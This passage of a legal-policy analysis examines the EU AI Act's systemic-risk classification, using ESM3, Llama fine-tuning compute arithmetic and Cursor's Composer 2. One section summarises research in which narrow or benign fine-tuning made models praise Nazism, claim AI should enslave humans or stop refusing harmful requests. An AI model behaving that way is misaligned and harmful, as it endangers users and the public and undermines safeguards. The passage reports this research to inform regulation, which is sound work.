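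ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict a protein's structure, find a sequence that fits a given structure and identify what a protein does. A biologist would call these distinct tasks, though someone outside the field might call them variations on one. The Act does not specify whether generality within a single field is enough to make a model general-purpose.

Qureshi and colleagues find some support in recital 98, under which models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning from the data itself, as ESM3 does when it fills in hidden parts. The open version of ESM3 meets the first condition, with 1.4 billion parameters. But the Commission combined the parameter and data conditions into its figure of 10^23 FLOP. A model of that size would need about 12 trillion training tokens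 to reach that figure, and the open ESM3 had about 320 billion.

The paper gives the large version's compute, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, as that of the smallest version, which actually used about 400 times less. Its claim that even the smallest version is at ten times the Commission's threshold is therefore wrong, though the large version does exceed the threshold.

The large version still fails the other half of the test, which requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other type of output gives them such a wide range of capabilities. Qureshi and colleagues accept that this means human language. They slightly overstate their case by writing that ESM3 never receives any, because its inputs include function keywords that its developers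 derived from written descriptions. But these keywords don't let the model hold a conversation or reason in words, so their conclusion still seems right.

The Commission's examples also count against classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose model. The Commission excludes models trained only to play chess, or only to model weather or physical systems, if they can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, even if their training used 10^24 FLOP.

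Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines give no clear way to count biological models as general-purpose. They overlook the exception for models that fail the test but can still perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission could therefore include ESM3 without changing the guidelines, but it would have to explain why protein design is a broader activity than modelling the weather. As things stand, ESM3 probably falls outside the definition. Recital 110 mentions biological weapons among the systemic risks, but a chatbot can also help someone build one, so the recital does not show that lawmakers meant to cover models that handle only proteins.

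The paper also suggests revising the guidelines to recognise generality within a field, amending Article 51 so that designation no longer requires general-purpose status, or using other laws, such as export controls. It describes designation as the easiest short-term remedy, preferably combined with new guidelines. An amendment would take much longer but fit the problem better. A broader definition of "general-purpose" would also impose documentation and copyright duties on large protein models that nobody considers dangerous.

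### The criteria for designation

If the Commission did accept ESM3 as general-purpose, it would next have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act contains seven criteria for this decision, which the law firm page Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. Here is how they apply to the large version of ESM3:

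| Annex XIII criterion | ESM3, large version |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | 98.5 billion |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | About 770 billion unique tokens |
| (c) Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP |
| (d) Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each type | Protein sequence, structure and function |
| (e) Test results, including range of tasks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Strong results on several protein tasks |
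| (f) High impact on the EU market through reach | Qureshi and colleagues give no figure |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Qureshi and colleagues give no figure |

The annex doesn't weight its criteria or set a passing score, and recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. ESM3's low compute would therefore count against designation without ruling it out.

Criterion (d) gives the most support for including ESM3 in the class. It lists biological sequences as an example and refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, which suggests that the Commission may compare a protein model with other protein models. But this wording doesn't make a protein model general-purpose, because it could apply to a language model that also reads DNA. Even among protein models, ESM3 was not the best at everything. Hayes et al. report that the large version scored 0.72 on one standard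 set of structure-prediction problems, against 0.86 for Google DeepMind's older AlphaFold2. ESM3's main advance was to combine prediction and design in one model.

Under Article 52, the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model.

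The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. If a provider fails to notify the Commission as required that its model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission can also designate that model, but the duties then date back to when the model first met the condition. The Commission says it may also fine the provider.

A provider designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation. Under Article 52, the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the European Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. EvolutionaryScale could not use this procedure just to repeat that a protein model was never general-purpose. It would have to challenge the decision in the EU courts.

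### Many users do not classify a model by themselves

Under criterion (f), the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. A model on a large cloud platform can easily reach that number. But the presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, and the model's class does not change until the Commission decides. A company with 50,000 business customers and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify anyone.

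The confusion partly comes from recital 111, which says a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. Article 51 does not automatically put a model in the class because of its reach, and a recital cannot add such a rule.

It is more debatable whether the Commission should designate an ordinary model because it is popular. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that the Act permits the Commission to consider reach and that some risks arise only from wide use. A chatbot with a slight political slant has little effect on one person, but it could shift public opinion if millions use it. Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think that harms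 from wide use are almost certainly happening already.

Röttger and colleagues would measure reach by counting the people who interact directly with a model each month, excluding those who only read its output. Companies that host the model would report how many people use it through their chat interfaces and APIs, and the regulator would add up the figures. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts and surveys because neither shows how many people use a particular model. They expect the threshold to be in the millions of users, far above the annex's 10,000. They leave open whether the Act lets the Commission demand these reports. This is a serious gap, since only the hosting companies have reliable data.

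The Act's definition of systemic risk is the main obstacle to designating an ordinary model. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that the definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act ties to the most advanced models. They think Annex XIII has the same limit, despite its broader criteria. They consider this a flaw in the law, because much simpler models can also discriminate or spread false information on a large scale. But on their reading, a designation based only on user numbers would be vulnerable in court. The Commission could reply that Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact", words that would be pointless if impact never mattered by itself. Its decision would be easier to defend if the model were not only popular but also fairly close to the most capable ones.

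### Has the Commission designated any model?

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model under the AI Act. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines. That law imposes its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The designation applies to ChatGPT as a service and does not determine the class of the models behind it.

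An unofficial page that describes a model as "designated" under the AI Act may be wrong. The writer may have confused the two laws, or may mean only that the model's estimated compute is above 10^25 FLOP, in which case the presumption applies without any designation. The reliable evidence of designation would be a published Commission decision. The official list that Article 52 requires would not be enough by itself, because it must cover all systemic-risk models, including those that entered the class through their compute.

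### A model above the line that is not among the best

Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2027. That is above the threshold but only about a sixtieth of the estimated compute for GPT-6 Astra. The company expects its model to be much less capable than the leading models and does not think it belongs in the systemic-risk class.

It must still notify the Commission within the two-week deadline. If it finishes its compute estimate on 1 March, it must notify by 15 March, even if training starts in April.

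The company can contest the classification, but it has to present its arguments with the notification, when the model may not be finished. It can submit forecasts instead of test results. A developer makes a forecast by training several smaller models, measuring how their test scores improve with compute and extending the trend to the planned size. The European Commission also strongly advises companies to describe anything else that affects capability, including the model's design, its training data and methods, the tools it will use and how much text it can handle at once.

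The burden of proof is on the company. Its arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, so a few disappointing benchmark scores would probably not suffice. The Commission will compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and consider how far its compute exceeds the threshold. In this example, both points help the company. But the guidelines do not specify how close to the leaders a model must be to count as one of "the most advanced", so the company cannot know in advance where the Commission will put the cutoff.

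A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission gives no example of a model that would qualify. A very large video generator with no dangerous uses might, but that is speculation.

Safeguards do not exempt a model. Even if a model refuses to help with cyberattacks and its provider bans users who try, the Commission's position is that the model still poses the risk and the provider must keep assessing and mitigating it. The provider can use its safeguards to meet its duties under Article 55. The Commission's position seems sensible, because safeguards can fail, and an exempt provider would no longer have a duty under the Act to check them.

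If a developer filters virus data out of the training set, as EvolutionaryScale did with the open ESM3, the model may never acquire the ability in question. The Commission counts data curation as information relevant to capabilities, so a provider could probably present such filtering as evidence of what the model cannot do.

The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the company's arguments, and the guidelines set no deadline for its decision. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only on the day the company learns of the decision. A company with a strong case therefore still needs to be ready to comply, unless the Commission accepts its arguments before the model meets the condition.

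Even after an acceptance, the company must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been substantially wrong or incomplete. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

This procedure does not address older models that have fallen behind newer ones. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the leaders in 2024, but its training compute is about 4 percent of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The Commission accepts that the standard for high-impact capabilities changes over time, which suggests that a model could eventually drop out of the class. But the six-month reassessment is only for models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII, and Article 52 has no equivalent for a model that entered the class because of its training compute. Its provider could perhaps submit a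 new notification with new arguments, but neither the Act nor the guidelines provide for this.

### Capabilities without a compute trigger

It is also unclear whether strong capabilities alone can put a model in the class. The hypothetical mixture-of-experts model from the previous section was trained with 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the compute threshold, and the Commission has not designated it. If it matched the best models in tests, its provider might already have the full set of duties.

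The wording of Article 51 suggests that a model's capabilities can put it in the class even if its training compute is below the threshold. As the European Commission reproduces it, the article classifies a model as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the compute figure only creates a presumption that it has them. The Commission also writes in its guidelines that a provider must comply from the moment its model meets either condition in Article 51.

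Footnotes in the same guidelines support a narrower reading. Until the Commission adopts further benchmarks by delegated act, a provider has to notify only if its model passes the compute threshold or results from a sufficiently large modification of a model with high-impact capabilities. On that reading, the provider in this example would have to assess systemic risks under Article 55 but would not have to tell the Commission that the model exists, which is an odd result. The Commission also hasn't yet specified the tools for evaluating capabilities, so the provider would have no official test to apply.

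The Commission's other explanations do not settle the question. The unofficial summary on its Article 52 page applies the notice duty to models that meet the compute threshold or have high-impact capabilities, but its *General FAQ* calls the whole capability route the "compute threshold condition".

Qureshi and colleagues treat capabilities, compute and a Commission decision as separate routes into the class, and emphasise that a model needs only one of them. That supports the broad reading, although compute is a presumption within the capability route. For ESM3, however, they ask for a Commission decision rather than relying on the broad reading. Hacker and colleagues say the Act relies mainly on compute in practice. They criticise this because it could miss smaller systems that critical infrastructure depends on, while covering very large models that few institutions use. Their account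 of how the law operates is closer to the narrow reading, but they do not address whether a provider below the compute threshold must classify its own model.

The broad reading fits the text of Article 51 better, but the Commission would struggle to justify fining a provider for not sending a notification that the Commission's own guidelines did not require. It would more likely designate the model, and the duties would then begin when it informed the provider. A company whose model is just under the threshold and has test scores close to those of the leading models should still record why it thinks the model is outside the class. According to Mätzler, the AI Office already assumed in its first requests for information that providers had checked.

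## Fine-tuning a large model: the one-third criterion

A hotel-booking company wants an assistant that answers customers as its own staff would. It downloads Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with nearly four times the compute of the systemic-risk threshold, and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on old support conversations. This changes the model's parameters, so the company ends up with a model that Meta has never tested. The company is now a downstream modifier. If it also became the provider, it would have to meet the systemic-risk duties in Article 55, so it needs to know how much it can change the model without becoming the provider.

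### The test and its indicator

No article of the Act covers the fine-tuning of an existing model. Recital 97 accepts that fine-tuning can produce a new model, and recital 109 limits a modifier's duties, but neither specifies when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission points to its general guide to EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after changes meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type.

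A booking company can't easily measure any of this, so the Commission added an indicative criterion under which the modifier becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a modification that large to change the model significantly, in ways that authorities and other firms may need to know about. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of data, which is relevant to the copyright policy and the training-data summary. For systemic-risk models, it adds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the risk. It cites no experiment to support setting the threshold at a third rather than a tenth or a half.

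The one-third threshold is "indicative", so staying below it doesn't guarantee that a firm won't count as a provider. If a company used a hundredth of the original compute to teach a model to design pathogens, it would change the model's systemic risk, and the Commission could treat the company as a provider without contradicting its own guidelines. A company above the threshold could likewise argue that its modification changed nothing significant.

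The European Commission takes a firmer line in its FAQ than in its guidelines, writing that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company could quote that sentence in its defence, but the same page repeats that the guidelines are not binding and that every case needs its own assessment. The criterion is probably a good guide to how the AI Office will treat a product, unless that product is dangerous by design.

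### Why the limit depends on the original model

The Commission chose a relative limit, rather than a fixed one like the Act's limit for systemic risk, because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute. With a fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP, for example, a company could train a model of 8 billion parameters on about 2.1 trillion tokens before becoming a provider, but Llama 3.1 405B on only about 41 billion. A relative limit removes this difference. The lower limit for small models shouldn't discourage anyone from modifying them, because modifying them also takes less compute.

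The number of tokens a company can use for fine-tuning before it reaches the relative limit depends on how much data the original model was trained on, not on the model's size. The Commission's worked examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and another with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion. A company that fine-tuned the first model on 2 trillion tokens would become a provider, because the limit is 1.1 trillion. It would not become one by fine-tuning the second on the same amount, because that limit is 12 trillion. This difference is defensible if extra data changes a model less when the model has already been trained on a lot of data, but the Commission does not make that argument.

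### What a third amounts to

If the booking company updates every parameter, which engineers call full fine-tuning, the formula of six operations per parameter per token applies to both the original training and the modification. With P parameters, D original training tokens and d fine-tuning tokens, the company passes the limit when

6 × P × d > (1/3) × 6 × P × D, or d > D / 3

The number of parameters cancels out. Meta used about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the company would need more than 5.2 trillion.

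A typical fine-tuning job might use a billion tokens. On this model, that takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/5,200 of the limit. At 40 percent utilisation, the job needs about 1,700 hours of H100 time, or a little over a day on 64 chips, whereas reaching the limit would take about 9 million chip-hours. Three passes over the data would bring the job to three billion tokens. Even if the company had ten million stored conversations of 500 tokens each, one pass over them would use about a thousandth of the compute needed to reach the limit.

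Many firms use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute. It freezes the original parameters and trains only some small matrices added to the network. Training still runs forwards and backwards through the whole network, but it skips the updates for the frozen parameters. It therefore takes roughly four operations per parameter per token instead of six, so the limit rises to half the original token count, or 7.8 trillion.

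Synthetic data lowers the token limit. For systemic-risk models, the guidelines appear to apply the broad count, which includes the compute used to generate private training data. Suppose the booking company has Llama write practice conversations and keeps one in ten. Generating ten tokens for each one kept takes 20 operations per parameter, and training on the kept token takes another six. The limit falls to a thirteenth of Llama's original training tokens, or 1.2 trillion, which is still 1,200 times the typical job.

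A product company would therefore have to spend on the scale of a model developer to meet the one-third criterion. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet it. It describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking and may change its approach as companies use more compute for modifications.

A practical argument for a high limit is that a low one could create more providers than the AI Office can supervise. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that 90 percent of companies will have deployed a fine-tuned language model by 2030. Such forecasts are unreliable, but even if only a tenth of companies did so, the AI Office could not supervise them all as providers.

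### When the original compute is unknown

The booking company can do this calculation because Meta published its figures, but many developers don't publish theirs. The documentation that downstream firms receive may not help, because the European Commission's list of what it contains does not include training compute.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed limit instead. This limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The table compares these fallback limits with the ones that would apply if the compute were known. Llama and Qwen are included only for scale, since the fallback limits don't apply when developers have published enough to estimate the compute.

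| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | One third of it | Fallback limit | Effect of the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 94 times lower |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 times lower |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 78 times lower |
| A hypothetical model designated as a systemic risk | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10 times higher |

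For a model like Qwen-2.5 72B, the limit would fall from 6 trillion tokens to about 77 billion. Ordinary fine-tuning would still fall well below that, but a company that trained the model on a large archive in a new language might exceed it. The last row shows an odd result for a model that the Commission designated despite its low compute, because the fallback would let a modifier use more than three times the original training compute.

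The fallback for ordinary models depends on the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, which it has already changed once. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the guidelines with the consultation draft, gives the draft's threshold as 10^22 FLOP. A third of that would be only 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

Without a public list of systemic-risk models, a modifier may not know which fallback applies. It is also unclear when a modifier counts as able to estimate the original compute. The guidelines refer modifiers to the annex, but Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are on average far outside the annex's 30 percent margin. A company that relied on such an estimate to claim a higher limit would be taking a risk, and would do better to ask the provider for the figure and keep a record of the answer.

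### What happens above the line

If the original model is not in the systemic-risk class, a modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties. Its technical documentation and its information for downstream firms need to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. This follows recital 109, which suggests adding to the existing documentation instead of rewriting it. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If further training takes such a model past 10^25 FLOP, whether it is in the systemic-risk class is a separate question.

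Llama 3.1 405B is above the systemic-risk threshold, so if the booking company's fine-tuning met the one-third criterion, the European Commission would presume that the modified model also had high-impact capabilities. The company would have to notify the Commission, giving its compute estimate, and meet all the duties in Article 55. These duties would apply even if the company sold only hotel rooms, because a chatbot on a public website counts as placing the model on the market.

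The Commission's FAQ is misleading here because it describes the duties for significant modifications as limited to documenting the changes and the new training data, without mentioning systemic-risk models. A company could argue that recital 109 also limits its duties under Article 55, so that it must assess only the risks its modification added. This argument has some basis, since the recital refers broadly to the obligations of general-purpose model providers. But the Commission applies the recital only in its passage on ordinary models, and it requires modifiers of systemic-risk models to meet the systemic-risk duties without any such limit.

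The company could still contest the classification in its notification. For instance, it might show that five trillion tokens of travel data had left the model good at bookings and much worse at everything else. The duties would apply until the Commission accepted that argument.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Companies can also fine-tune a model without ever holding its weights. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, the company cleans its data and uploads it, and the model's provider runs the training on its own infrastructure. The provider typically charges for the volume of data and again when the company uses the tuned model. The company usually accesses the tuned model through the provider's API.

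In that case, it isn't obvious who has modified the model. In a footnote, the European Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment and adds that who controls the weights "may be" an important factor. If the provider keeps them, it is probably the modifier, and the tuning is further development of its own model. The provider can also screen the uploaded data, test the tuned model and withdraw it, none of which Meta can do once someone has downloaded Llama.

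The counterargument is that the customer chose the data and decided what the model should learn. Under Article 3, a company that has a model developed for it and markets the model under its own name is a provider, and the original provider's tuning service could be seen as that company's contractor. The footnote doesn't rule out this reading, because it makes control of the weights only one factor among others. The case is easier when a company tunes an open model on rented cloud servers, because the company controls the weights even though it doesn't own the chips.

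The answer doesn't matter for a billion-token job, because neither party would cross the threshold. It would matter for a very large job on a closed model, where the customer would probably face the fallback limit. Such a customer should settle the question with the provider before training starts.

### Prompting and retrieval

The booking company might not need to fine-tune at all. It could write detailed instructions for the model, called a system prompt, or use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant entries in the company's hotel database and adds them to each question. Neither technique changes the model's parameters, so even an elaborate setup uses no training compute and cannot reach a third of the original compute.

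In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result by defining the two terms. After reviewing several hundred papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including the interface. Under these definitions, prompts and databases belong to the system, so changing them doesn't modify the model. An assistant that remembers a customer's preferences between conversations also leaves the model unchanged if it only adds the stored preferences to the input.

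Some techniques are less clear cases. In prefix tuning, a company trains a short string of numbers that the network processes along with its input, while the original parameters stay fixed. This takes some training compute, but very little. Quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer bits to save memory, can change a model's answers but needs no training. It would therefore never meet the one-third criterion, however much it changed the model's behaviour.

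### What small fine-tunes can change

The main objection to the criterion is that a fine-tune can make a model much less safe with a tiny fraction of the compute the criterion requires. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that the answer did not mention. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers to harmless questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazi ideology or claiming that AI should enslave humans. It did so 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

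Models trained on similar tasks with secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up an apparent intention to harm from the training data. If each of the 6,000 examples were 1,000 tokens long, one pass over them would use six million tokens, less than a millionth of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

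Fine-tuning on ordinary business data can also weaken a model's safeguards. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. On average, the models firmly refused 42.6 percent of a set of harmful requests before fine-tuning and less than 10 percent afterwards. The safeguards weakened most when the researchers left customers' personal data in the messages.

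*SafeTune* (2026) reports a similar result for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.0 to 57.5 percent, and the model began to explain how to make illegal substances. Its score on a medical exam fell only from 52.5 to 50.6 percent, so a developer who tested only its medical knowledge would have missed the change. The researchers could undo much of the damage in seconds by adjusting the weights, but in one careless attempt refusals fell to 13.5 percent and the medical score to 20.7 percent.

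The experiments on business data used small models, which are far from the systemic-risk class and may not know enough to give dangerous answers. A large model that stops refusing dangerous requests is a bigger problem because it knows more. Its capabilities haven't changed, but more people can use them, and that could be a significant change in systemic risk, which is the Commission's real test. The Betley experiments also give no reason to think larger models are safer, since the effect was nearly absent in weaker models and strongest in the most capable one.

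The Commission's best reply is that the original provider should already have allowed for this in its own risk assessment, because anyone who publishes a model's weights knows that people will fine-tune it and that some will remove its refusals. The Commission's reasoning implies this, since under it the modifier is responsible only for changes that the original provider could not reasonably foresee.

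That reply works better for the general danger than for particular models. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, studied 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, and models often improved on some tests but got worse on others. A provider can foresee that fine-tuning might weaken its safeguards, but not how a given customer's data will affect them. Under the guidelines, nobody has a clear duty to test the result as a model if the modification is below the one-third threshold.

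### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

An alternative is to measure how much the modification changed the model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models, and treating a large enough difference as one reason to call the modified model a new one. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the paper in October 2025 in the same collection of external studies as those on compute and reach.

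Their preferred method compares capability profiles. It uses a scheme set out in *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, which divides ability into four areas:

- attention and scanning
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Evaluators label test questions by how much of each ability they demand, and they work out a model's level in each area from how well it copes as the demands rise. To compare two models, they add up the differences between the levels, ignoring whether each went up or down:

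d = |C1 − C1'| + |C2 − C2'| + |C3 − C3'| + |C4 − C4'|

C1 to C4 are the original model's levels and C1' to C4' are the modified model's. If fine-tuning changed a model's levels from 4.0, 4.5, 4.0 and 3.5 to 4.0, 4.8, 3.8 and 3.0, the distance would be 0 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.0. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using only the largest difference, here 0.5. They prefer the sum because the distances of successive modifications add up as long as each ability keeps moving in the same direction, so a regulator can track a series of small changes.

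The second method compares answers question by question. Two models with identical scores may get different questions wrong, and a capability profile would miss that. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the original and the modified model each answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with those scores would agree about 65 percent of the time. If these two agree 90 percent of the time, their CAPA score is about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means they are no more alike than unrelated models. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities each model assigns to every option, which a company may not be able to get through an API, but a cruder version needs only the answers.

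Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth, and because the second method depends heavily on the choice of questions. But relying on capability profiles is a serious weakness if the aim is to catch unsafe fine-tunes. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* describes models that complied with up to four times as many harmful requests after harmless training in various languages, and the change had little to do with their general capability scores. The medical model in *SafeTune* might also have shown almost no distance from the original model on a capability test. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention adding the model's tendencies to the profile as a remedy, but they leave that for future work.

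They set no threshold for either method because they regard that as a policy choice. They expect testing to be "moderately burdensome", though a company could reuse the same evaluations to check whether its model is general-purpose. The tests may need little computing power. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on documenting fine-tuned models, reports that a full audit of fine-tuning procedures like the ones it covers took minutes to hours of compute, and concludes that access to the model is the bigger obstacle. The paper also notes that a test of one trained version does not describe the next. A booking company that retrained its assistant every month would have to repeat the test or find a way to assess the whole procedure.

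Compute is much easier to check than behaviour. A company can calculate compute before training starts, from numbers it already has, but it can test the model's behaviour only after paying for the training. The European Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check because so many firms must apply them, and it concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy. Safety test results are also less stable than the scores suggest. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and with the evaluator that grades the answers. Fine-tuned models sometimes produced incoherent text, which automated graders could not judge reliably. If the law depended on such a test, a company could choose one that its model passed.

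Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a regulator might use a simpler proxy, such as money, data or compute, possibly relative to the amount used in the original training. The one-third criterion is a proxy of this kind. But they would set a limit only after running experiments on each common type of modification to see whether the proxy predicts changes in behaviour. They expect the results to vary, because LoRA takes fewer resources than full fine-tuning and because it is much easier to remove a skill from a model than to add one. The Commission has published no such experiments for its one-third figure. Compute still seems the better first filter, since it spares thousands of firms a test they don't need, but it is weak evidence that a modified model is as safe as the original.

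### Combining compute with a risk check

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a middle course. They were writing about the consultation draft of the guidelines, but the one-third criterion survived into the final version, so their criticism still applies. They would keep it and add consequence scanning, a structured review of what could go wrong because of the modification. If the review finds a major new risk, the modifier becomes a provider even if it used very little compute. They sort changes into three classes:

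| Class | Examples | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Insubstantial modification | Retrieval from an ordinary company archive; light fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data | Does not become a model provider |
| Substantial modification | More than a third of the original compute; fine-tuning on hate speech; changing weights to remove refusals | Becomes the provider of the modified model |
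| New model | A new architecture; training from scratch; in general, distillation | Has the full provider duties |

Hacker and Holweg would apply the duties in Articles 53 and 54 when a modification significantly increases any risk relevant under the Act, such as discrimination or false statements about people. They would apply those in Article 55 only when the modification changes systemic risk. They would treat retrieval as a substantial modification only in extreme cases, such as connecting a model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency.

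Under this test, the booking company might already be a provider. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a model that is fine-tuned on news reports about real people and then generates false accusations against one of them. They consider this fine-tuning a substantial modification, at least for the ordinary duties. Fine-tuning on support messages full of customers' names and travel plans raises a similar concern, though the company could probably avoid it by removing the personal data first. Article 55 would probably not apply unless the fine-tuning also weakened the model's safeguards against serious misuse.

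The proposal is closer to the Commission's real test than the FAQ is, because it treats a dangerous modification as significant even if it used little compute. But it goes further than the guidelines, because it covers a greater tendency to defame people, which does not change a model's generality or capabilities and may not change its systemic risk. Its other weakness is that it relies on the modifier to scan for "major" risks, a term nobody has defined. A company that becomes a provider if it finds such a risk has a reason not to look very hard.

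Hacker and Holweg also consider a reading under which firms that modify a general-purpose model take on none of a model provider's duties. Article 25, the Act's rule on who takes over a provider's responsibilities, covers the modification of high-risk systems but not of general-purpose models. They reject this reading because it would let a firm turn a systemic-risk model into a hate-speech bot without either the firm or the original provider having to assess the result. They admit that only the Court of Justice can settle the point. If the court accepted this reading, the one-third criterion would have no legal basis.

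Staying below a third does not protect the booking company from claims for damages, because the guidelines cover only the AI Act. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a provider by substantially modifying a model should also count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026. The directive covers injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. For other harms, such as defamation, national tort law applies whether or not the company is a provider.

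## When heavy further training makes a product company a provider

Cursor makes a programming tool in which an AI model reads, writes and tests code. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, its own model for the tool, built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor appears to have used about three times as much compute on the modification as Moonshot used on the original. That would make Cursor the provider of Composer 2 and would probably put the model in the systemic-risk class. This analysis relies on incomplete public figures and doesn't show that Cursor broke any rule. Cursor may already have notified the Commission, but outsiders wouldn't know because there is no public list of systemic-risk models.

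### What the companies have confirmed

Cursor confirmed the connection to Kimi only after users spotted references to it and pressed the company, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model, with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Moonshot said it was proud to see its model "provide the foundation", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

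Cursor changed the model in two stages, first by continuing its pre-training on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and Cursor adjusted all the parameters based on the quality of its solutions. Cursor does not give the total number of tokens or operations for either stage.

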